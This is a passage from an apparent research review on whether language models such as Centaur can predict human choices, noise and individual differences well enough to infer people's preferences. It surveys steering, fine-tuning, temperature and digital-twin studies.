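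The embeddings were still ahead, but by much less than the gap between 14.2% and 66.2%. Much of that gap may exist because Zhu and colleagues fitted the embeddings, but not the stated probabilities, to human data. The two studies aren't directly comparable, however. Marantz and Plonsky took their embeddings from OpenAI models built to produce embeddings, so they did not compare one model's answers with its own embeddings. They also point out that almost any choice between such vague descriptions could be rational, so the task tests how well a model predicts preferences and reactions to wording more than how well it predicts mistakes.

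### Finding and changing biases inside a model

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with probes by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's embeddings, or subtracting one, while the model runs. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in an embedding. If it represents a bias, adding it should strengthen the bias and subtracting it should weaken it.

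The probes in *CogBias* distinguished prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it with an average accuracy of 97.8%. An earlier version had exceeded 99%, but only because the probe detected an instruction to think carefully that appeared in one set of prompts. The revised prompts had matching structures, but one set described a mental shortcut as reliable and the other as unreliable, so the new probes may likewise have detected what the prompts advised. Steering against the learned directions reduced biased answers by 26–32%. This was only 1.6% better than steering with random directions, so most of the reduction probably came from disturbing the network, whatever the direction.

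Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced anchoring bias more precisely in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They gave four Qwen and Llama models 100 factual questions, each preceded by an irrelevant number in a sentence about a slot machine. They ranked the connections inside each network by how much they contributed to the number's effect on the models' answers. Then they reran the questions with the top-ranked connections carrying the signals they would have carried without the number, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

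In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the top 5% of connections removed about 92% of the effect of a low number. When Owusu and colleagues instead chose the connections by their ranking in the instruction-tuned version, restoring them removed 29%, even though the two lists shared about two thirds of their entries. Instruction tuning seems to have rerouted the bias without removing it. The tuned Qwen's answers moved further towards the irrelevant number than the base model's. The location of the bias also varies between model families. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) traced anchoring to the early layers of a Llama model, and Owusu and colleagues found the same in theirs, but in Qwen the important connections were in later layers.

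*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) shows that a model's attitude to risk can be steered too. The researchers, who also built Arithmetic-GPT, had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, make 3,000 choices between gambles. After each choice they kept the gamble it had picked and replaced the other, so the kept gambles gradually mapped its preferences. They fitted a regression from the model's embeddings to this map and used the weights as a steering direction. Adding the direction made the model more likely to choose a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $5, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering also changed its risk ratings for 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping. A direction built from lists of words about danger and safety barely affected its choices between gambles.

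A direction inside a model that predicts a tendency doesn't always control it. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a slot machine on which players lose 10% of each bet on average. Models that could choose their bets often staked a larger share of their money after a loss, as problem gamblers do. In Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, a probe could partly predict from the embeddings how aggressively the model was betting. Steering the model along the probe's direction didn't change its bets, but steering it along the average difference between bold and cautious rounds raised them, and removing that difference lowered them.

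The comparison somewhat favoured the second direction, because Lee and colleagues chose the layers where it had the most effect and then tested the probe's direction in the same layers. But Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split for truthfulness and sentiment. They tried a range of directions between the best probe and the average difference, and limited how much each could disturb unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the average difference as the best direction for detection. A probe gains accuracy by correcting for variation unrelated to the concept, and that correction can point it away from what changes the model's behaviour.

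These interventions all concern biases in a model's own answers. Finding what a model represents about people's biases would require a different experiment. Researchers could ask a model to predict what people will choose, find a direction in its internal representations that changes those predictions, and check whether the model's own choices stay the same.

Even an excellent probe for human choices would lack something preference inference needs, which is a way to predict how choices change when people want different things. Binz and Schulz's gambling prompts all gave the same goal, to maximise the dollars received, so their regression was not fitted to choices made with any other goal. If a prompt described someone who loves gambling, the embedding would change, but nothing in the fitting would make the prediction change correctly. To fix this, researchers would have to fit the regression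 to people with several known preferences, then test it on preferences left out of the fitting.

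## What does fine-tuning on psychology experiments add?

Fine-tuning a language model on human choices adjusts the network so that its own next-token probabilities come closer to what people did, whereas fitting a regression to its embeddings leaves the model unchanged. The amount by which the model's predictions improve is a rough measure of what pretraining left out. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

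### How Centaur was built

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 with the same kind of session transcripts. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, including choices13k, slot-machine tasks, memory tests and category learning. In one transcript, the participant chooses a sure 3 points over an 80% chance of 4 points.

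They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Retraining all of these would take a great deal of computing power, so they used low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to each layer. If X is the input to a layer and W is its original table of weights, the output changes from XW to

Y = XW + α · X · L₁ · L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables of new weights and α sets how much they count. In a layer that takes in 8,000 numbers and puts out 8,000, W has 64 million entries. At the width Binz and colleagues used, which was 8, the two new tables have only 128,000 entries between them. Across the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters.

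The training loss included only the tokens that recorded participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the untuned Llama and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, each suited to particular tasks. One was a version of prospect theory for gambles.

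They then tried experiments that differed more from the training data. In the two-step task, participants choose a spaceship to take them to a planet, then ask an alien there for treasure. Psych-101 includes that version, and the new one replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a task in which people choose between two sources of reward. The last tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

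| Test | Untuned Llama | Centaur | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Reward task with a third option | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 | – |

On familiar experiments, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Llama therefore came close to the psychologists' models before any training on these experiments, and Binz and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised them in pretraining. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because they can adjust to a participant as the session goes on, while each psychologists' model used one set of parameters for everybody.

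The share of Centaur's accuracy that was already in Llama varies a lot between tasks. On the magic-carpet task, which has two options, guessing scores 0.69. Llama improved on that by 0.06 and Centaur by 0.18, so pretraining accounted for about a third of Centaur's improvement. On a task with three options, guessing scores 1.10 and the improvements were 0.48 and 0.68, so pretraining accounted for about 70%. Some of the gap between Llama and Centaur may have little to do with human behavior, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how the transcripts work.

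Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) give another reason to think so in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task's structure but did not fine-tune them on the task. These models fit human choices almost as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Llama may therefore have done worse on this task partly because it lacked information about how the game works.

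However, three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for other purposes predicted human behavior no better than the base model, so fine-tuning in itself doesn't explain the gain.

Predicting new participants in familiar experiments needs very little of what a large model learns from text. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 base models on Psych-101. The smallest Qwen3 model, with less than a hundredth of Llama's parameters, improved from 0.731 to 0.528, while their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. A model 23 times larger than the smallest Qwen3 scored only 0.019 better. They averaged over a different set of tasks, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

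New experiments are a better test of general knowledge about people, and the results are mixed. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's predictions improved on tasks outside its training data by an average of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. That is twice the loss from reasoning training, though the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.1. Oh and Gobet tested their 14 tuned models on 18 new experiments from the same collection. Only three beat the best untuned model in the study, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, although all 14 had beaten it on familiar experiments. Most of the tuned models were smaller than that one, so fine-tuning may still have improved them. But the result suggests that a larger base model may predict behavior on an unfamiliar task better than a smaller model trained on human choices.

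### Earlier choices and missing instructions

Centaur's prompt includes everything a participant has done so far, and several critics suspect that the model relies on this record more than on the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) tested the two kinds of information separately. In some experiments, Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when the prompt contained only the choices and no task, while in others it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

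Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports this. For choices13k and an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could expect given that people's choices vary. Centaur could beat this ceiling because the estimate treated each choice separately, while Centaur could use patterns across a participant's choices. In choices13k, people answered each problem five times, so their first answer is a strong clue to the next four. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice separately, it only matched the psychologists' models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling.

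This result is still respectable, because matching a specialised model of gambling without any history requires using the gamble itself. But it is much more modest than the headline comparison.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time a response was due. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the misleading order, and on two of the four with only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

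The instruction to output J is a questionable test of understanding. The rest of the transcript still showed a participant pressing various keys, so anyone predicting the participant's behavior should have given those key presses more weight than the instruction. Deleting the task instructions is a cleaner test. Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts in every comparison, so it made some use of the task instructions, but it evidently did not need them to predict behavior.

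The tests in which Oh and Gobet removed information from the transcripts show how far these findings extend. In 27 experiments with eight of their fine-tuned models, they measured the share of a model's improvement over guessing that survived each deletion:

R = (ln k − score after deletion) / (ln k − original score)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score from guessing. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing.

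| What the prompt contained | R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the permitted responses, and details replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and the permitted responses | −0.26 |

The strongest version of the shortcut criticism is therefore wrong for these models, since the last row would be close to 1 if choices alone were enough. Xie and Zhu's result held up on the two tasks with strong sequential patterns that they had examined, but those tasks weren't typical.

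The negative values probably exaggerate how much the models depend on the details of the task. A model that had only lost information could predict even odds and score 0. A negative score means the model made confident predictions that were wrong, perhaps because the edited prompts looked unlike anything in its training. A model trained on prompts without details might extract more information from the choices.

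The second row is more worrying for preference inference. An experiment's instructions usually state the participant's goal, such as winning as many points as possible. Deleting the instructions reduced the models' gain over guessing by only 16%.

### Letting the model choose

A model can also predict each next choice well but behave nothing like a person when it makes the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right on most rounds, because players mostly stay with one machine. But if the same model plays the game, it may never switch machines, even after the rates swap.

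They had Centaur play this game and two others, feeding its own choices and their results back into the prompt. The player in the slot machine game was a simple learning formula, not a person, so this part of the study only indirectly tests resemblance to people. Centaur predicted the player's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's play looked more like the player's.

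The horizon task gives a more direct comparison, and Centaur's training data included it. People choose between two options, sometimes once and sometimes six times in a row. They explore more when they have more choices left, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the psychologists' model, but when it made its own choices, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left, or improve over the six choices as people do. Binz and colleagues had reported a close match on the same task, with average rewards of 54.12 for Centaur and 52.78 for people, and similar levels of exploration. The two research groups measured different features of the choices, and a player can earn a typical reward without exploring when a person would, but these facts don't fully explain why their findings on exploration differ.

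The third game was a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model did. When Centaur played the game itself, it made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

These extra errors matter for a model of bounded rationality because someone who used Centaur to interpret a real person's sorting would expect the person to mistakenly stick with an old rule too often, and would excuse deliberate choices as errors. Sticking with an old rule is a well-known human mistake, so a researcher who checked only whether Centaur made it, and not how often, would count the extra errors as a success.

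### From predictions to theories

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur should not be called a model of cognition, however well it predicts behaviour. In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur's could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the training data. They also argue that calling behaviour boundedly rational means little unless someone specifies the bounds, such as the mental effort each step takes.

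Binz and colleagues have evidence that Centaur, as trained, models people specifically. In one test, it acted as a participant predicting what other players would do in economic games. It predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones 35% of the time, and human participants had also been better at predicting human players. But this doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the network could have learned from other data.

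Preference inference needs only the right probability for each choice, so in principle it can work without modelling the mechanisms behind those choices. But without mechanisms, it is difficult to get the probabilities right for people whose preferences are unlike those in the data. Prospect theory separates the value function from the decision weights, so a modeller can change how much a person values money without changing how they distort probabilities. Centaur has no known equivalent of this separation. The transcripts may also omit the cause of an error. Orr and colleagues point out that the original experiments could include pictures and time limits, while Centaur receives only text, and nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to the text versions.

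Researchers can get a mechanism out of Centaur by using it to guide an explicit theory. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read the data and suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz and colleagues then found that in every choice Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but approval from a more reliable expert. A new rule that averaged the two strategies fit about as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7, and can be written on one line.

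Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues automated a similar search without any people (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, September 2026). Language-model agents started with two textbook theories of how people choose between products. In one, people use only the most reliable rating that differs between the products, and in the other, they choose the product that wins on more ratings. In each of 25 cycles, the agents designed experiments to distinguish between the two current theories, Centaur answered as 25 simulated participants per experiment, and the agents rewrote whichever theory did worse.

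Jagadish and colleagues then tested the results on ten experiments with real people. They measured the squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each product:

| Theory | Error on human choices | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable differing rating | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Count of ratings won | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Best theory found using Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
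| Second theory found using Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Theories found using people | 0.018 | 13 points |

In the best theory, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable, stop if one difference stands out, and otherwise weigh all the ratings. It did almost as well as theories that the same system had derived from those ten human experiments. The two textbook theories were easy to beat because both ignore the size of a difference. Still, the agents could have produced a theory of Centaur's quirks, but they didn't. The main comparison left out the untuned Llama, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from fine-tuning.

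Jagadish and colleagues think the search worked despite Centaur's known faults because Centaur only had to be right about whatever distinguished the two competing theories. Inferring preferences is harder because it requires estimating a quantity. To estimate how much someone cares about money, an observer needs each probability to be accurate, not just the ranking of two explanations. The task was also favourable because it closely resembled an experiment in Psych-101, its choices were independent of one another, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

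### Training a model to explain choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a model to give reasons for its predictions. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant, and about 90% of the choices13k problems. For each problem, the model wrote 12 chains of thought, each ending in a prediction of the share of people who would choose each option. The main reward was

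1 − |predicted share − actual share|

so a prediction of 60% when 71% of people chose an option earned 0.89. Training then made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

On the held-out problems, this model had a mean squared error of 0.0148. Two versions that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to give the numbers directly, one of them by Centaur's method, had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155. The differences were not statistically significant, and all three models were off by about 12 percentage points on a typical problem. They did better than a prospect-theory model with neural-network components (0.0204) but worse than the best specialised network (0.0113).

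When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo reason about shares on a similar set of these problems, the errors were roughly eight times as large. A much smaller model can use chain of thought to make fairly accurate predictions if its training rewards agreement with people instead of correct answers, so chain of thought doesn't have to make predictions too rational.

The model calculated expected values from the start, and its explanations referred more often to psychological factors and biases as training progressed. Expected value and risk aversion were the most common ideas in its reasoning, each making up roughly a third. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty also appeared. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with the choices of a simulated expected-value maximiser, the explanations shifted to comparing expected values, although risk aversion still came up occasionally.

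Zhu and colleagues suspect that this kind of training mostly brings out theories the model had already absorbed from text. A model pretrained before prospect theory existed would probably not have invented it. If they are right, the base model already encoded which biases people have, and the human data taught it how much weight to give each one in a particular gamble. A second experiment fits this explanation. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a weaker model, failed to calculate expected values in its reasoning, and the training worked much less well. Gemma still predicted choices about as accurately as Qwen when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it to give the numbers directly, so a model can apparently learn the numbers without being able to state the reasons for them.

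A model's stated reasons could help an observer separate mistakes from tastes, but the training can't favour a true explanation over a false one that predicts equally well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. If a model explains that people take the ticket because they overestimate a 5% chance, it has classified the choice as an error. But the reward depends on the predicted share and, to a small extent, the answer's format. The model would get the same reward for explaining the choice as a love of gambling, if it predicted the same share.

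### What preference inference can use

To infer preferences from a series of choices, an observer multiplies together the probabilities of the individual choices:

P(c₁, c₂, c₃, … | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | c₁, r) · P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, r) · …

Each probability depends on the reward function r and on the person's actual earlier choices. The observer never needs the model to produce a whole session by itself, so the failures Namazova and colleagues found are less damaging here than they would be if the model were replacing human participants. The important question is whether the probabilities change correctly when r changes.

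A model can predict very well and still fail on this point. Suppose it has learned that people tend to repeat their choices, so after one ticket it predicts another with 95% probability, whether or not the person enjoys gambling. In the earlier example, the first ticket multiplies the odds that the person enjoys gambling by about 3.3. The next nine leave the odds unchanged, because the model gives them the same probability under either preference. Over all ten tickets, the Boltzmann observer would multiply the odds by about 140,000.

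The cautious observer is right if people repeat their choices out of habit, but people also repeat them because they still want the same thing. Psych-101 doesn't record what each participant privately wanted, so earlier choices are often the best available clue, and a model trained on these transcripts learns to use them in place of r.

The results without history are therefore more relevant. When Centaur predicted each gamble separately, it was about as good as existing psychological models. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained came within about 12 points when given only the problem. Both results suggest that fine-tuning can correct much of the excessive rationality of prompted assistants, at least for gambles like those in the training data.

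As with the regressions on embeddings, neither result shows what a model would predict if the person had a different goal. Participants in the same experiment usually receive the same instructions, and the options and payoffs are enough to identify the experiment. A model can then learn what people do in it without using the stated goal, which would explain why deleting the instructions made predictions only slightly worse. If someone rewrote the instructions to describe a participant trying to lose points, a model like Centaur might still predict the choices of someone trying to win.

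## Do language models capture noise and differences between people?

To infer preferences, an observer needs to know how consistently people choose as well as what they choose on average. In the Boltzmann rule, β describes this consistency, so it determines how much a single choice reveals. In the ticket example, the person either wants only money or also gets $3 worth of pleasure from gambling. The last two columns show how much their choices multiply the odds that they enjoy gambling:

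| β | Takes the ticket if they want only money | Takes the ticket if they enjoy gambling | After one ticket | After ten tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 55% | × 1.2 | × 4.3 |
| 1 | 27% | 88% | × 3.3 | × 140,000 |
| 3 | 5% | 99.8% | × 21 | × 17 trillion |

Jeon and colleagues note that as β approaches infinity, a choice becomes a strict constraint that rules out every reward function ranking another option higher.

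Choices alone can't determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a known reward function for calibration. A language model that accurately predicted how consistently people choose might supply the missing information.

### Two explanations for a 70/30 split

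Suppose 70% of people take the ticket and 30% take the $6. Everyone might have the same mild preference for the ticket and follow it 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always take the ticket and the rest never take it.

| | Everyone is inconsistent | Two groups with firm preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the ticket | 70% | 70% |
| Share who switch when asked again | 42% | 0% |
| Chance that someone who took the $6 takes it again | 30% | 100% |
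| What a helper should do | Choose the ticket for everyone | Ask each person once and follow their answer |

The 42% is the chance of choosing a ticket and then the $6 (0.7 × 0.3), plus the chance of choosing them in the reverse order (0.3 × 0.7). If the inconsistency is error, a helper in the first population should treat each choice of the $6 as a mistake. In the second population, the same policy would give three people in ten the wrong option every time.

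Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that one anonymous choice per person can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part. If the same people choose twice, researchers can distinguish the cases by subtracting how often people disagree with their own earlier choice from how often two different people disagree. The difference is 42 − 42 = 0 points in the first population and 42 − 0 = 42 points in the second.

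The same 70% could also include people who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 40% firmly want the ticket and the other 60% toss a coin, 70% take the ticket. To detect this group, an experimenter has to let people decline to choose.

A language model that predicts 70% is equally accurate in all these cases. But if people actually have firm preferences and an observer assumes that each person chooses their preferred option only 70% of the time, the observer will learn far too little from each choice.

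### How consistent people are

Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analysed an experiment in which 142 people chose one gamble from each of 91 pairs, then did so again about two weeks later. On average, people changed slightly more than 29% of their choices, but the majority's choice changed in only four pairs. If all the pairs were equally difficult, a 29% switching rate would mean people chose their usual option about 82% of the time.

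If everyone had the same probability p of choosing a gamble, the share who switched would be 2p(1 − p). This formula's predictions were close to the actual rates but usually too high, especially when people were almost evenly divided. Lasting differences between people would produce this pattern. Assuming two groups, one leaning towards the majority's choice and the other away from it, improved the fit. The splits in this experiment therefore seem to reflect both noise and real disagreement, with noise apparently the larger part.

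People are more consistent within a single session. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave people the same gambles four times and found that two of a person's answers to the same problem matched 80.7% of the time. Repeating the problems in the same order made no difference, so the variation did not seem to come from what people had just seen. With practice, people became more consistent and relied more on simple rules, but their choices came no closer to expected value, so there was no sign that their biases shrank.

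The amount of noise also depends on the problem. Spicer and colleagues found that choices were more consistent when the expected values were further apart. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt studied one million decisions on 11,000 problems and found that complexity made choices much noisier. Complexity explained more of the estimated errors than people's closeness to indifference between the options did. An observer who ignores complexity could also think people are more averse to risk than they are.

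Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) disagree about the cause. In their experiment with repeated lotteries, choices were more random when prominent features of the options conflicted, and difficulty did not explain the randomness. They suggest that some of the randomness is deliberate. If so, some switching reflects what people want, and a rationality model that treats all switching as error would be wrong.

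### Answers that barely vary

A language model normally generates text by choosing each token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token.

A language model can give the same answer repeatedly, even at a temperature of 1. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports an experiment on how the words "only" and "even" affect judgments of ability. A model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only", while people's ratings varied. The model assigned nearly all of its probability to one answer, so sampling again returned the same answer.

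Using different models doesn't necessarily add variety either. *Artificial Finance* (2025) put 14 financial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in 100 separate sessions each. On at least five questions, all the models had the same median answer.

Newer models' answers also vary too little. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each showed no variation within a pair of conditions in one experiment. Too little variation inflates Cohen's d, which makes experimental effects look too large. The average error in d was 0.80 for a smaller Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three frontier models. Chiron, a model trained on human data, reproduced the effects and the spread of answers more accurately.

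On SimBench, instruction tuning worsened predictions when people were divided, but Hu and colleagues found that base models' predictions became more accurate as people's answers spread out. However, a model that gave every answer equal probability on every question would also do better when people disagreed, so this result doesn't show that base models can tell which questions divide people.

### Why temperature does not reproduce human noise

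Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but researchers disagree about whether this helps. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends testing different temperatures and suggests choosing the one that brings answers closest to those of humans. It also cites the opposing view that a model's probabilities reflect only its confidence, which has no meaningful connection with variation among people.

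In an example from operations management, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that higher temperatures spread out a model's answers and brought their distribution closer to people's. This comparison included only runs with a usable answer. But for word associations, where people say the first word that comes to mind, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that answers from three models varied less than those from 100 people at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature also generally made the models' answers less typical of people's.

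For a choice between two options, dividing the logits by a temperature T is like setting β to 1/T in the Boltzmann formula. This shrinks the gap between the logits by the same factor on every problem, whereas human noise depends on the problem. Suppose that people pick the better gamble 95% of the time on an easy problem and 60% of the time on a hard one. A model that calculates both expected values correctly might give the better gamble a probability of 99.9% on both problems. A temperature of about 2.3 lowers this to 95% and a temperature of about 17 lowers it to 60%, but no single temperature can match both human rates, because the model starts from the same probability on both problems.

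A single temperature could work for every problem if the model's logits were already closer together on problems that people find hard. Otherwise, the noise has to depend on the problem. Enke and Shubatt found that accounting for complexity substantially improved models of people's choices. Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence explains only part of the assistants' errors, and even a temperature set separately for each problem wouldn't correct the rest.

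Reasoning makes temperature harder to interpret because the model samples many tokens of reasoning before it answers. A higher temperature may change the wording of a calculation without changing its result. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that turning on reasoning made Anthropic models' answers consistently less varied in a task that involves listing words that begin with a given letter.

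It is also unclear whether a hundred samples from one model represent one person on a hundred occasions or a hundred people. The 70/30 example shows why an observer needs to know which.

### Describing the person in the prompt

Researchers often try to reproduce differences between people by adding facts about a person to the prompt, a method called persona conditioning. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201. Before each transcript, they added an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. They measured whether this improved predictions of that participant's responses.

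The effect ranged from d = −0.02, a slight loss of accuracy, to d = 0.02, a slight gain. It was no larger in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

One possible reason is that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which may reveal more than their age or education. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports a similar result for opinion surveys. When models already had eight of a person's answers, adding demographic facts typically improved the Brier score (the squared error of predicted probabilities) by only 1–3%. The improvement was even smaller when the models had more answers, although demographic facts helped more with comparisons between groups.

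Demographic facts can also be uninformative in themselves. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) found that a model predicted where someone would go next more accurately when it had more days of their movements. Age, gender, occupation and income produced no detectable improvement, and they were no more useful without the record of earlier stays. The model did respond to these facts, since incorrect ones reduced its accuracy.

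### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, usually a language model with a long record of that person's answers in its prompt. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an early result from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each participant, in which twins predicted participants' answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%. That is about 88% of the accuracy achieved by predicting that people will repeat the answers they gave to the same questions earlier.

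Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to 19 new studies and compared their answers on 164 outcomes with those of their twins. They ran GPT-4.1 with three kinds of prompt:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
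| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy for that pair is 0.83. By this measure, a model with no information about the person was 98% as accurate as the full twin, so high accuracy is little evidence that a twin captures an individual. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers, and a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

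Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical model for each outcome, using the same questionnaire data and up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the language model isn't the only limitation. Hundreds of questionnaire answers may contain little information about how someone will respond to something new. Using Centaur in place of GPT-4.1 gave worse results.

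The twins also tended to be too rational and too well informed. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, in a well-known experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on text about the well-known experiment.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a revised version of their study that uses Claude Opus 5.5. They simulated 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews and survey answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers. Simulations given only demographic facts matched 60.4%, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by always giving the most common answer. People repeated 79.5%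 of their own answers two weeks later.

But the interviews and surveys did not help predict choices involving real money. Participants played five games in which they shared money, trusted someone with it or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

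The simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues call this hyper-rationality, but a participant who gives money away may just be generous. If so, the simulation misrepresents that person's preferences, and making it more error-prone would not correct the mismatch.

### Differences without noise

Most of these simulated populations vary too little. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the survey part of Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation was 70% of the human figure when the simulations used demographic facts and 87% when they used interviews and surveys.

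A simulation's answers could vary too little even if it captured every lasting difference between people. On graded survey questions, people's answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. If this means that lasting differences account for 76% of the variance, a simulation that always gave each person's typical answer would have a standard deviation of √0.76, or 87% of the human one. Park and colleagues' simulations happened to have the same percentage, but they still got many individual differences wrong.

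Their simulations seem to lack the noise. Park and colleagues corrected their correlations for inconsistency in both people and simulations, and the size of the correction implies that two runs of the same simulation correlated at about 0.95 or more. Exaggerating the differences between simulated people would restore the total spread, but each simulated person would still be far too consistent.

### What a person's earlier answers add

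A person's earlier answers contain information about both their preferences and their consistency. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured the two in 2,057 people who answered the same 49 questions on two occasions. It divided the variation around each question's average into three parts:

- People's general tendency to answer higher or lower accounted for 6.4%.
- Lasting differences specific to a question accounted for 54.8%.
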